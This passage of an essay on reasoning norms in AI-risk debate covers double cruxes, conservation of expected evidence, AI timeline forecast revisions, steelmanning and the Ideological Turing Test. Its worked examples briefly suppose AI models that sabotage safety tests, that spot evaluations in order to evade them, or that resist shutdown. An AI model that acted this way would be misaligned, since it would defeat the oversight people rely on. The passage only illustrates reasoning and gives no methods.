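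However, part of the result was unavoidable. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Participants may also learn little about the rest of the century from seven years of evidence. They could also read the same question differently. If they learned that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person might picture it defying a government, while a skeptic might picture a minor incident that fit the question's wording.

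The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would bring them much closer, since otherwise they would already disagree less. Dina and Emil are an exception because they disagree sharply about the crux itself. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future but still disagreed about extinction, so a near-term crux could settle little of their disagreement.

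The groups came closer when they looked further ahead. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

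In the study, 22 capable people, paid to look for cruxes and helped by moderators, found none that would close much of the gap between them. The study cannot show whether double crux works better than other kinds of discussion, since it had no comparison group, its participants were chosen because they disagreed, and they looked for events that would resolve by 2030 rather than any belief that might separate them.

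In a separate project, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find informative questions, and the organisers of the adversarial collaboration also considered cruxes that experts had proposed there. *Conditional Trees*, the institute's later report on the project, describes 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters judged how informative the answers would be about human extinction from AI by 2100. The average interview question due to resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That is encouraging for people who write forecasting questions, but eight people are a small sample, and popular questions are an easy standard to beat because people may choose them for reasons other than informativeness.

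Better questions may still miss the source of a disagreement. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a LessWrong post that discusses the institute's method, argues that people often disagree because they see the world in different terms. Asking everyone the same conditional questions then shows which answers matter to each person, but not how that person thinks the world works.

### Listing agreements instead

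Some authors on opposite sides of the AI debate have instead written together about their common ground. In April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. That November, they and three of AI 2027's authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

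They agree that AI will have an economic impact on the scale of the internet's, and that it may still fail at routine tasks in 2029. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, so developers should not rely on training alone to make AI safe. Kapoor and colleagues support independent audits, more openness from developers and greater government capacity to track what AI companies do. They oppose letting AI control critical systems on its own, or improve itself without anyone watching.

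None of these points is a double crux, because a double crux has to be something the two sides disagree about. The list is still useful, because a government can require audits without first deciding whether superhuman AI is three years away or thirty. It also suggests why near-term evidence may not settle the argument, since an AI that fails at routine tasks in 2029 would surprise neither side. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a "middle ground" is hard to find, and warns that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

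### "Crux" as a word for any important question

In ordinary English, a crux is the central point of a matter, and writers on AI risk often slip between this meaning and CFAR's. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people also use "crux" for a question whose answer could change their minds dramatically, however unlikely that answer is. They call such questions "red flags" when the answer would raise the estimated risk. But their own use of "crux" is looser than Sabien's, since their best crux would leave about 95% of the median pair's gap in place and so is not a double crux in his sense.

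An author might write, "A key crux is how hard alignment turns out to be". This could mean that the author would stop expecting disaster if alignment proved easy, that their opponents would start expecting it if alignment proved hard, or only that the question matters. Readers can't tell which, so they don't know whether evidence on the question would change anyone's mind. If the author expects disaster mainly because they think alignment is hard, the sentence also mostly restates the disagreement.

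Suppose an author writes, "If today's training methods kept the next two generations of models honest, my probability of catastrophe would fall from 40% to below 10%." Readers would then know what evidence to look for and which conclusion it would affect, and could ask how likely the author thinks that outcome is. The author would also have publicly committed to updating if it happened. An author with five reasons of similar weight can say so rather than present one of them as a crux.

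Tyre thought the greatest benefit of CFAR's double crux class was that it spread the word "crux", because people could then ask one another directly for the belief that would change their minds. Lewis thought the community already had too much jargon and that "look for key considerations" would do. If an author calls every important question a crux, the word adds jargon without telling readers which belief would change the author's mind.

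## Saying what would change your mind

An author can also say what would change their mind without using the word "crux". A mind-change statement has the form "if I saw E, I would believe H less", where H is a claim and E is something people could observe. For example, an author might write that their probability of catastrophe would fall if today's training methods kept models honest.

A crux is a fact about someone's beliefs. People can have one without telling anyone or even noticing it, and it may be something nobody can observe, such as a moral principle. A mind-change statement is something an author says publicly, so it can be insincere or mistaken. It can also concern evidence too weak to be a crux, such as a result that would lower the author's confidence from 80% to 70%.

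Saying what would change your mind is also different from making a falsifiable claim. The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to separate scientific theories from others. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, regardless of who believes the theory. For example, "All swans are white" rules out a black swan. "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" rules out nothing that anyone could observe next year, but a person who believes it can still say which results would make them less sure.

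Different people will change their minds in response to different evidence. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and the company Mechanize disagree about how much benchmarks mean. A high score could therefore move one forecast earlier and leave the other unchanged.

### Expected evidence has to balance

An author who says how they would react to a result has also committed themselves to a reaction if it doesn't occur. H can be true together with E or without it, so

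P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability of H and E together is the probability of E multiplied by the probability of H given E. Doing the same for the second term gives

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

Today's credence is therefore a weighted average of the possible later ones, as it was for the crux questions in the adversarial collaboration.

Suppose an author gives a 30% probability to the claim that the next generation of models will sabotage safety tests. She thinks there is a 20% chance that an audit of today's models will find sabotage, and says that this would raise her credence to 70%. Then

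0.30 = 0.70 × 0.20 + P(H|not E) × 0.80

and P(H|not E) must be 0.20. If the audit finds nothing, she has to drop to 20%. If she insisted that she would stay at 30%, the average would be 38%, not 30%.

LessWrong users call this rule conservation of expected evidence. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the site's reference page on the rule, stresses that it covers the size of each change as well as its direction. In the example, a 20% chance of rising 40 points balances an 80% chance of falling 10 points.

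The rule allows an author to say that a clean audit would reassure her only slightly, but not that it wouldn't reassure her at all. Suppose her credence in sabotage is 30%. She thinks audits are so poor that this one has only a 5% chance of finding sabotage, though a discovery would raise her credence to 95%. A clean result then lowers it to about 27%.

Under the rule of conservation of expected evidence, the possible results of an experiment cannot all raise confidence in the same claim. Yudkowsky's "Conservation of Expected Evidence" takes its example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 attacked the way courts convicted them. The courts treated a bad life as proof of an accused woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. An alignment author would make the same mistake by treating a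 failed honesty test as proof that a model deceives people and a passed test as proof that it deceives them well. If the author gave deception a 30% probability before the test, both results cannot raise it, because the average of the two later probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal 30%.

Readers can seldom catch this mistake because they usually see only how the author interpreted the result that occurred. If the author says before the experiment how they would react to either result, anyone can check whether the two reactions balance.

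### What alignment authors said and what happened

The AI Futures Project's revisions to its forecasts are an unusually good test of this convention. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), Kokotajlo listed information he would look for and how it would probably change his mind. The main milestone was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

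Three items on his list named something people could observe:

- If METR's trend in task length kept its current pace or accelerated, he would expect the milestone sooner.
- If AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, he would move towards shorter timelines, and if it only doubled or grew less, towards longer ones.
- If he got a reliable trend in "coding uplift" (how many times faster AI makes software engineers), he would at least re-estimate the model's parameters and might rebuild the model around it.

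The first condition was met within months, at least for now. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown was more likely than not in the next year or two, so the balance rule suggests that continued speed should have moved him more than a slowdown would have.

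He had published an estimate of how much the pace mattered. In a simplified version of the model, where task length grew exponentially, the milestone arrived in 2034, or in 2030 if task length doubled every four months. In April he adopted four months as his median doubling time.

The other reasons for the 2026 revisions were a mixture of conditions he had named and things he had not foreseen:

| Reason given | Had Kokotajlo named it in December? |
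|---|---|
| METR's trend stayed fast (April) | Yes, with its direction |
| The group switched to a new version of METR's measurements (April) | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the task length he thought the milestone required from three years to one (April) | No, though he had called the requirement uncertain |
| Some researchers at AI companies stood by their early dates (April) | No |
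| Anthropic's revenue kept growing about tenfold a year (April) | Partly, since his thresholds covered AI revenue for the whole of 2026 |
| The group had new estimates of coding uplift (August) | Yes, as a reason to change the model, without a direction |

It is hard to tell how much of the April revision came from the conditions he had named. Cutting the required task length by two-thirds could matter a lot, and a reader in December could not have known that an impressive new model would prompt that cut.

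By August, the group gave more weight to coding uplift than to METR's trend or revenue, as Kokotajlo had said it might. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives a simple version of the new method that readers can check. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes engineers twice as fast today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the doubling time were ten months, the wait would be 42 months. Publishing a formula like this is a way of saying what would change your mind, because anyone can calculate how a new measurement would change the date.

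Kokotajlo remarked in December that he had some private information, planned to revisit his forecast within three months, and expected to update towards shorter timelines. This fits the balance rule less well, because someone who expects to be persuaded should normally have changed their forecast already. He could still be consistent if a change towards longer timelines was less likely but would have been larger, or if his published forecast left out some of the private information. Also, the rule applies to probabilities, so a median date can be more likely to move one way than the other without breaking it.

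The April update's subtitle is "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later during 2025. But AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. He made one of those moves in 2022, after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. This run suggests that his earlier updates were too small, but it doesn't prove it, since five moves are few and AI progress may have surprised him repeatedly in the same direction.

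Other authors have published parts of a mind-change statement. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the author admits a specific mistake. He had expected AI to handle easy-to-verify software tasks about four times longer than those in METR's suite, but the factor now seemed to be around 20. He had also switched from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting faster progress. Readers can see what he got wrong and by how much, but an admission afterwards does not commit an author the way a condition stated beforehand does.

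In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. That date has not arrived, and the forecast alone does not show what he would believe if he turned out to be wrong. He also finds it unclear whether Anthropic meant that its prediction was more likely than not to come true.

### Safe conditions, surprises and changed interpretations

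An author can appear open-minded, with little risk of having to change their mind, by naming a condition that is very unlikely to be met. Suppose someone who gives an 80% probability to an AI catastrophe says they would drop to 5% if a mathematician proved that advanced AI is safe. If they think such a proof has a one in a thousand chance of appearing by their deadline, its absence by then should raise their estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

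To deal with this, readers can ask how likely the author thinks the condition is and by when it could occur. Kokotajlo's revenue condition does well on both, because it covers a single year and includes results that would shift his view in either direction. An unlikely condition can still be honest, since some beliefs deserve great confidence, but readers learn from it how firmly the author holds the belief, not what to look for next.

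A harder problem is that people often cannot foresee what will persuade them. In December, the AI Futures Project reported that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new data had. Kokotajlo thought he might change his mind because of "arguments I haven't thought of yet". People may not know what persuaded them even in hindsight. In the notes on his forecasts, Lifland writes twice that he forgets why he updated. Kokotajlo said he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague, then added that it probably convinced him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions.

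This is a good reason not to treat a list of conditions as complete. Kokotajlo called his own list "nowhere near exhaustive", so he broke no promise by changing his mind for a reason not on it. But authors can usually name some of the evidence they are waiting for, and they can record their reasons when something else persuades them. If an author nearly always changes their mind for unlisted reasons, readers learn that the list is a poor guide to the author's thinking.

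The third worry is that authors will reinterpret a result once they know it. In a small example from the August update, the group graded AI 2027 and found that its biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI. It then wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier but the survey it had picked showed no change. The group may be right about the survey, but it would have had less reason to question it if the forecast had succeeded.

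In the same update, the group clarified that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, though in practice some authors had left these out. Under the new wording, a delay caused by regulation would not count against a forecast.

Writers can make reinterpretation harder by fixing the measure, the threshold, the date and the size of the update in advance, and by keeping the original text online. They can also avoid looking at a model's output while choosing its inputs. The AI Futures team tried to do this in August and disclosed one exception, that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. They also acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

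A completely rigid condition would be a mistake too, because a measure can become unreliable or impractical. Kokotajlo noticed in December that METR's method could give a model a shorter task length after it had improved on some of the tasks. He also worried that METR would more or less have to stop measuring the trend by 2027, because long tasks are expensive to build and to time people on. An author who relies on one measure can name a substitute beforehand, as he did with coding uplift.

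### Do open-minded people forecast better?

Psychologists call the disposition behind this convention actively open-minded thinking. It includes weighing new evidence against a favoured belief, spending enough time on a problem and considering other people's opinions. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) tested whether people who score highly on a questionnaire about this kind of thinking make better estimates.

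In one study, 183 people saw collections of coloured balls and other objects for four seconds at a time. They could look again as often as they liked before saying which type was most common and giving a range they were 80% sure contained the total number. Scores for open-minded thinking accounted for about 3% of the variation in correct choices and 8% of the variation in how often the ranges contained the right number. People with higher scores did better largely because they looked more often.

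In the second study, 220 people got a fixed number of looks, and the advantage disappeared. That suggests open-minded participants had been more willing to collect information, not better at using it. But participants had no earlier opinion about the objects, so the experiment could not test whether open-minded people are better at giving up a belief they already hold, which is the ability a mind-change statement is supposed to show.

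In the third study, 200 people predicted ten American football games from a past season and could ask for facts about each one. When the team with the better record won, open-minded thinking accounted for about 4% of the variation in correct predictions. In the four games with surprise results, where the evidence favored the losing team, people who had collected more facts did worse. Open-minded participants also tended to do worse in those games, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

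These effects are small, and the tasks took minutes. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied a task closer to AI forecasting. In a two-year tournament, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events, and open-mindedness was again among the traits associated with accuracy. The participants were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general public, which is presumably true of many forum authors as well.

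There is also some evidence about the act of updating a forecast, separate from a person's willingness to do so. Good Judgment (2022), a forecasting company, compared first forecasts with updated forecasts made on the same days, so both groups had access to the same news. The updated forecasts had 23% lower error scores on average (0.278 against 0.362). Updating may not have caused the whole difference, because people who return to a question may be more diligent or know more about it than those answering it for the first time. The company also has an interest in showing that its methods work.

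Most research on open-minded thinking relies on what people say about themselves. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, asked 1,692 people how far they thought beliefs or opinions ought to change with evidence, and compared the answers with their views on politics, religion, science and conspiracy theories. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that such questionnaires predict performance on reasoning tasks well, but warn that researchers seldom measure the disposition by what people do. Questionnaires would work especially poorly on LessWrong users, because the site's guide for newcomers tells them which answers the community admires.

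## Steelmanning, charity and the Ideological Turing Test

People can say on a questionnaire that they take opposing views seriously and still be unable to state one. Rationalist writers have four practices for handling an opponent's view, and they often confuse them. The differences are clearer when a critic applies each practice to the same argument. Suppose an alignment researcher called Farid posts this:

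> We can't trust safety tests. Any model smart enough to be dangerous would know that we were testing it.

Interpretive charity means choosing the most reasonable reading when the words allow several. If Farid writes in a post that "we can't trust safety tests", he could mean that tests provide no evidence about safety, or that passing one isn't enough to show that a model is safe. A charitable critic assumes he means the second, unless something else in his post rules it out.

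Steelmanning means building a stronger argument than the one the author gave. The critic might point out that a model needn't be especially smart to recognise a test, because its training data probably describes many tests and a lot of them look artificial. This argument is more worrying than Farid's because it could apply to weaker models too. But Farid didn't make it, and it leaves out his claim that dangerous abilities and the ability to spot tests appear together.

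Rapoport's rules, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett named after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, set conditions that a critic has to meet before criticising a view. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, quote the first, which is to restate the view so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". The critic then lists points of agreement and anything they have learned, and only then objects. For example, a critic might restate an argument about testing AI models as, "You think the abilities that make a model dangerous also let it spot a test, so tests fail when we need them most." If the person who holds the view accepts this summary, the critic can reply that a model might be dangerous in one field, such as designing viruses, and still be bad at spotting tests.

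In the Ideological Turing Test (ITT), the critic tries to pass for a believer by writing a defence of Farid's view. People who share the view then try to tell the critic's defence from those written by real believers. The name refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human.

| Practice | What the critic produces | Who can say whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive charity | A reading of Farid's words | Anyone who checks it against his post |
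| Steelmanning | A new argument near Farid's | Anyone who compares the two arguments |
| Rapoport's rules | A summary of Farid's view, then a criticism | Farid, for the summary |
| Ideological Turing Test | A statement in a believer's voice | Judges who share Farid's view |

Brand and colleagues describe steelmanning as an echo of Dennett's rule, but that rule lets an opponent reject a critic's summary of their view, and steelmanning doesn't. Steelmanning is also easy to confuse with charity. *Against Steelmanning* (2018), a post on a sceptics' blog, limits charity to cases where a critic has to choose between plausible readings, whereas a steelmanning critic edits the argument even if its meaning is plain. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* added that some kind acts are neither. Replying "let's pretend you never said that" to a vile remark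 may be charitable in the everyday sense, but it doesn't interpret the remark.

### Where the names come from

The principle of charity comes from the philosophy of language. Neil Wilson named it in the late 1950s, and W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson developed it into an account of how people understand a stranger's words. If a translation makes a speaker seem to believe obvious falsehoods, the translator has probably got a word wrong. In this form, charity is a method for finding out what people mean, not for improving what they said.

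Rationalists recommended steelmanning before they had a word for it. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (Davis, 2024) quotes Steven Kaas's 2008 advice that people who want to find the truth, and not only to be on the right side of a dispute, should fix their opponents' arguments. Kaas added that you must fight both the creature you meet and the most horrible thing anyone could build from its corpse. "Steelman" came later, as the opposite of "straw man", a weak version of an argument that a critic attacks in place of the real one. By August 2016 the word was familiar enough for the blogger Ozy Brennan to publish a post called "Against Steelmanning".

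The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) in 2011. The EA Forum's reference page *Ideological Turing test* defines it as a test of whether someone can state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents do. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), the LessWrong author Rob Bensinger uses a version that asks only whether people can correctly describe someone's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can imitate that person's jargon.

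### The argument for repairing arguments

Advocates of steelmanning start from the premise that a claim can be true even if its defender argues badly. Refuting a bad argument for a claim is therefore weak evidence against the claim, unless the critic has reason to think that someone would have made a better argument if one existed.

Steelmanning makes a search for strong arguments more thorough, so finding none is stronger evidence against the claim. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 40% probability and searches carefully for a strong argument in its favor. They expect to find one 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If they find none, their credence should fall to about 14%. If they instead read only a newspaper article, which would contain a strong argument 10% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false, finding none should lower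 their credence only to about 39%.

The second premise is that critics usually meet weak versions of a view. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's example of someone who dismisses the possibility of human-level AI after reading an argument for it in the media. People who worry about AI can also meet weak versions of the opposing view. A commenter under Bensinger's post suggested that people who find the first arguments for AI risk unconvincing tend to stop reading, so their objections stay undeveloped. Researchers who worry about AI could learn something by improving those objections, though the commenter thought it might be better to pay reasonable sceptics to study the subject properly.

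The last premise is that the critic can repair the argument and that the repaired version will sometimes reveal something true. Davis compares this to programming, where he often accepts a colleague's suggested change to his code with changes of his own. Programmers find this so ordinary that they have no special name for it. Similarly, if someone's criticism of his ideas has a fixable flaw, he would rather fix it and learn from the result than refute the original and learn nothing.

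The comparison is useful but limited, because programmers usually agree on what a program is for and can run it to see whether a change works. A critic who repairs an argument has no such test, and may mistake a version they like better for a stronger one.

The case for steelmanning is easier to make in academic philosophy. Another commenter under Bensinger's post argued that when one paper criticises another, readers mainly want to know which conclusions are correct, so the critic should notice if the original argument fails but a similar one works. Lawyers also have a practical reason to steelman. *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recommends it to students who have to understand the best case against their own side. The post also describes how people fail at this by deciding that the strongest arguments against them are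 bad.

### When the repair replaces the argument

The most common complaint about steelmanning comes from people whose arguments others have repaired. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He tries instead to understand and address the premises behind someone's most important decisions. Yudkowsky agreed with him that year, and rejected steelmanning again in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The interview prompted *In favor of steelmanning* (2023), which states in its epistemic status that its author knows only part of the debate and heard about the interview second-hand.

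A critic tends to build the steelman from premises they already accept. If Farid makes a claim about dangerous models, but his critic thinks the real problem with safety tests is their cost, the critic's "strongest version" of Farid's argument may be about cost. Whether the critic then agrees with that version or refutes it, Farid's original claim remains unanswered. Farid may also find it harder to see that he made a mistake, because the critic has removed it without telling him.

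*Against steelmanning*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, credits Brennan with the observation that steelmanning can turn into strawmanning. A commenter under Davis's post explained how this can happen even when the critic is sincere. Suppose Farid has five reasons for his view. He leaves out one because it seems too obvious and two because they would take too long to explain. The critic slightly misreads the other two and then strengthens them. The result may be weaker than Farid's own case, and the critic can't tell because they have never seen that case in full.

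Davis accepts that this happens, and says that someone who would do very badly on an ITT should say "I don't get it" and leave the argument alone. But he thinks people often understand a comment well enough to get something useful from it even if they could not have written it. The commenter still objects that people who have misunderstood usually think they have understood.

Steelmanning can also mislead third parties. When a critic refutes what he calls "the strongest version of Farid's argument", readers may credit him with fairness, skip Farid's post, and conclude that Farid's view fails even at its best. This is a guess about readers, like Ezra Klein's worry about epistemic statuses.

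The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey, whom *Against Steelmanning* cites, distinguish three ways to attack something weaker than the real opposition. A critic can distort what an opponent said (a straw man), pick the weakest opponent available (a weak man), or invent an opponent nobody can identify (a hollow man). Someone who answers worries about AI by quoting the weakest post they can find is attacking a weak man, even if the quotation is exact. Aikin and Casey argue that strengthening an argument can also be a fallacy, which they call the iron man. If Farid had been careless, a critic who gave him a sophisticated argument would credit him with reasoning he hadn't done, and waste the time of anyone who wanted to know whether he was right.

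### What people mean by charity

Bensinger has a lower opinion of charity than of steelmanning, because a steelmanning critic at least admits to changing the argument. People who say they are being charitable may be trying to find out what someone believes, to improve the argument, or just to be friendly. He thinks combining these aims is dangerous, since what someone believes is a question of fact that politeness doesn't affect. He would keep only the aim of correcting one's own bias against opponents, which he calls "non-uncharitableness".

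The ambiguity also makes criticism easy to avoid. If an argument makes someone's position sound absurd, they can call the argument uncharitable without saying what a fairer version would be. A commenter under Bensinger's post described a debate website whose moderators took the principle of charity to mean that people are basically good. So they banned cynical arguments, which made it hard to debate corruption.

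Another commenter imagined Alice saying that it is raining. Bob thinks hard about what she might mean, then asks whether she is talking about some sort of precipitation and whether she finds the weather uncomfortable for walking. Her meaning was obvious, and his effort takes him further from it.

Other readers thought Bensinger was blaming the word for people's mistakes. One had only ever seen "charity" used in his non-uncharitable sense and asked for examples of the harm. Another quoted Scott Alexander, who describes charity as assuming that when you can't see how anyone could believe something so stupid, it's more likely that you have misunderstood than that they have reasoned badly. On this definition, readers should keep trying to understand an argument but needn't think better of it once they do. Bensinger considered for a while that the ambiguity might be useful, because it lets people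 abandon a false belief by claiming they meant the more sensible thing all along, but he later decided the word did more harm than good.

A university teacher who commented on the EA Forum copy of *In favor of steelmanning* doubted that the terminology matters much in conversation. They had spent years trying to be charitable and teaching students to do the same, but had almost never stopped to choose between steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test (ITT). They saw charity as a virtue, like honesty, and steelmanning and the ITT as things a charitable person might do.

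### Can people pass for their opponents?

Brand and colleagues turned the ITT into an experiment, partly because they distrusted questionnaires about open-mindedness. They recruited 600 people in the UK, split equally between vegans and non-vegans, supporters and opponents of Covid-19 vaccines, and Leave and Remain voters in the Brexit referendum. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know which side the writers were on, rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons from 1 to 7.

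An imitation passed the relative test if real supporters of the position rated it at least as highly as they rated one another's reasons on average. It passed the stricter absolute test if they rated it 6 ("agree") or 7 ("strongly agree").

| Position imitated | Average rating of real reasons | Average rating of imitations | Passed relative test | Passed absolute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
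| Non-vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| For vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Against vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Leave | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |
| Remain | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |

Brand and colleagues see high mutual understanding in these results, though they admit that a reader could find the failures surprising. The relative test was not always demanding. Vegans needed a rating of only 4 ("neither agree nor disagree") to pass as non-vegans, because the researchers rounded the average rating for real reasons to the nearest whole number.

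The researchers had also expected people who passed to think better of their opponents. On the absolute test, 70% of those who passed in the veganism study rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. On the relative test, the figures were 58% and 56%. The larger gap is probably due largely to non-vegans, who found the absolute test much easier than vegans did because vegans agree so strongly with reasons for being vegan. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, only slightly more than the 38% of those who failed. People who said they often researched a topic, or discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass, and on the absolute test for veganism they were less likely to.

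The design also made imitation easier. The researchers removed sarcasm and insults from the reasons and rewrote them in the first person where necessary, so an imitator who wrote with contempt could still pass. This editing suits Bensinger's version of the ITT, which is about substance. The design is further from Caplan's version, because raters said whether they agreed with a reason and were not asked to spot an impostor.

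A study of American voters came closer to that. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, by Jason Dana, Kris Nichols and the blogger behind Experimental History, used data from 2019. The researchers randomly assigned 902 online participants to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because", so about half had to pretend. Then 746 readers each judged 16 statements as real or fake and earned a bonus for correct answers. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them.

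The readers did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party. Strong partisans were as good as moderates at pretending, and writers could not predict how convincing they would be. A statistical program classified about 70% of the statements correctly from their words, so the fakes did differ from the real ones in ways that people missed. Passing a test like this may therefore reflect the judges' skill as much as the writer's. One reader of the study objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that in a real Turing test the judges can ask questions. Farid's critic could probably fake a hundred words on why safety tests fail, but would find it harder to answer if Farid's colleagues asked which tests fail and why.

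Results also depend on the subject. Dana, Nichols and their co-author mention an experiment by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI risk. The nearest evidence is the adversarial collaboration on AI catastrophe, where understanding the other side's arguments did little to reduce disagreement.

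Arguing for the other side may make people feel warmer towards those who hold that view. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 students argued for their own view or the opposite one on a divisive policy, either in an online debate or in writing. To win, a student had to give the better argument and convince judges that they meant it. Immediately after writing for the other side, students felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them (by 0.45 standard deviations), but the effect was undetectable some weeks later. Debating for the other side had a smaller effect that lasted. The researchers assigned sides at random but ran all the debates before the writing sessions, so the difference between debating and writing could have another cause.

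Students who won changed no more than students who lost, so preparing the argument seems to have mattered more than passing the test. Students who argued for the other side also moved towards its position, by 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.51 after debating. This shift might help reduce hostility, but it is a mixed result for anyone using the ITT to find the truth, because the students moved towards whichever side they had to defend, and the opposite view can't have been the better one for everybody.

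### A question or a person

Davis sees the turn against steelmanning as a failure of the rationalist community. In 2008, he says, its members admired people who fixed an opponent's argument, but by 2017 they were hearing that this was bad because Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had said so. His account is unfair to Yudkowsky, who gave reasons in the same message. Yudkowsky argued that a steelman is usually weaker than what the other person believes, and that if the person has no good argument, it is false to pretend that they do. He was also objecting to steelmanning people, whereas Kaas had recommended fixing arguments.

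Several readers of the two posts resolved the dispute along those lines. One wrote that steelmanning is best for positions, and the ITT for negotiating with or persuading a particular person. Bensinger and Davis are both closer to this view than their titles suggest. Bensinger recommends steelmen as a way to think of new possibilities, and Davis would ask for an ITT from someone who kept misrepresenting him. Davis rejects a rule that critics must pass an ITT before they may object, because it would stop people from telling him about flaws they can already see. He had a personal stake in the question, since he had quarrelled with Sabien over whether he had misread one of Sabien's posts.

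Whether to steelman a view or state it as its holder would depends on the purpose of the post. Someone who wants to know whether safety tests work should collect the best arguments on both sides, including ones nobody has made, even if Farid wouldn't recognise them. Someone who writes that Farid is wrong is making a claim about his argument, and should state that argument in a form he would accept. This seldom requires a full ITT. A quotation and two sentences of summary are usually enough, and Farid can correct them in the comments.

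A post can do both if the author says which is which. Yudkowsky allows for this when a critic offers a steelman openly as a product of the critic's own assumptions. Farid's critic might write:

> Farid says any model smart enough to be dangerous would spot our tests. I disagree, because a model could be dangerous in biology and still be poor at spotting tests. I find it harder to answer the argument that even weak models may have read about our tests. Farid doesn't make that argument, and I don't know whether he believes it.

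## Written discourse guidelines and the moderation disputes over them

In early 2023, two LessWrong authors tried to write down how rationalists should argue. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), and Rob Bensinger responded with *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). Both turn habits into general rules, such as stating your confidence and separating what people said from how you interpreted it. Neither author could enforce these rules, but LessWrong's moderators can enforce their own standards. Their longest dispute over doing so ended in August 2025, when Habryka announced a three-year ban in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025).

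### What the two codes ask for

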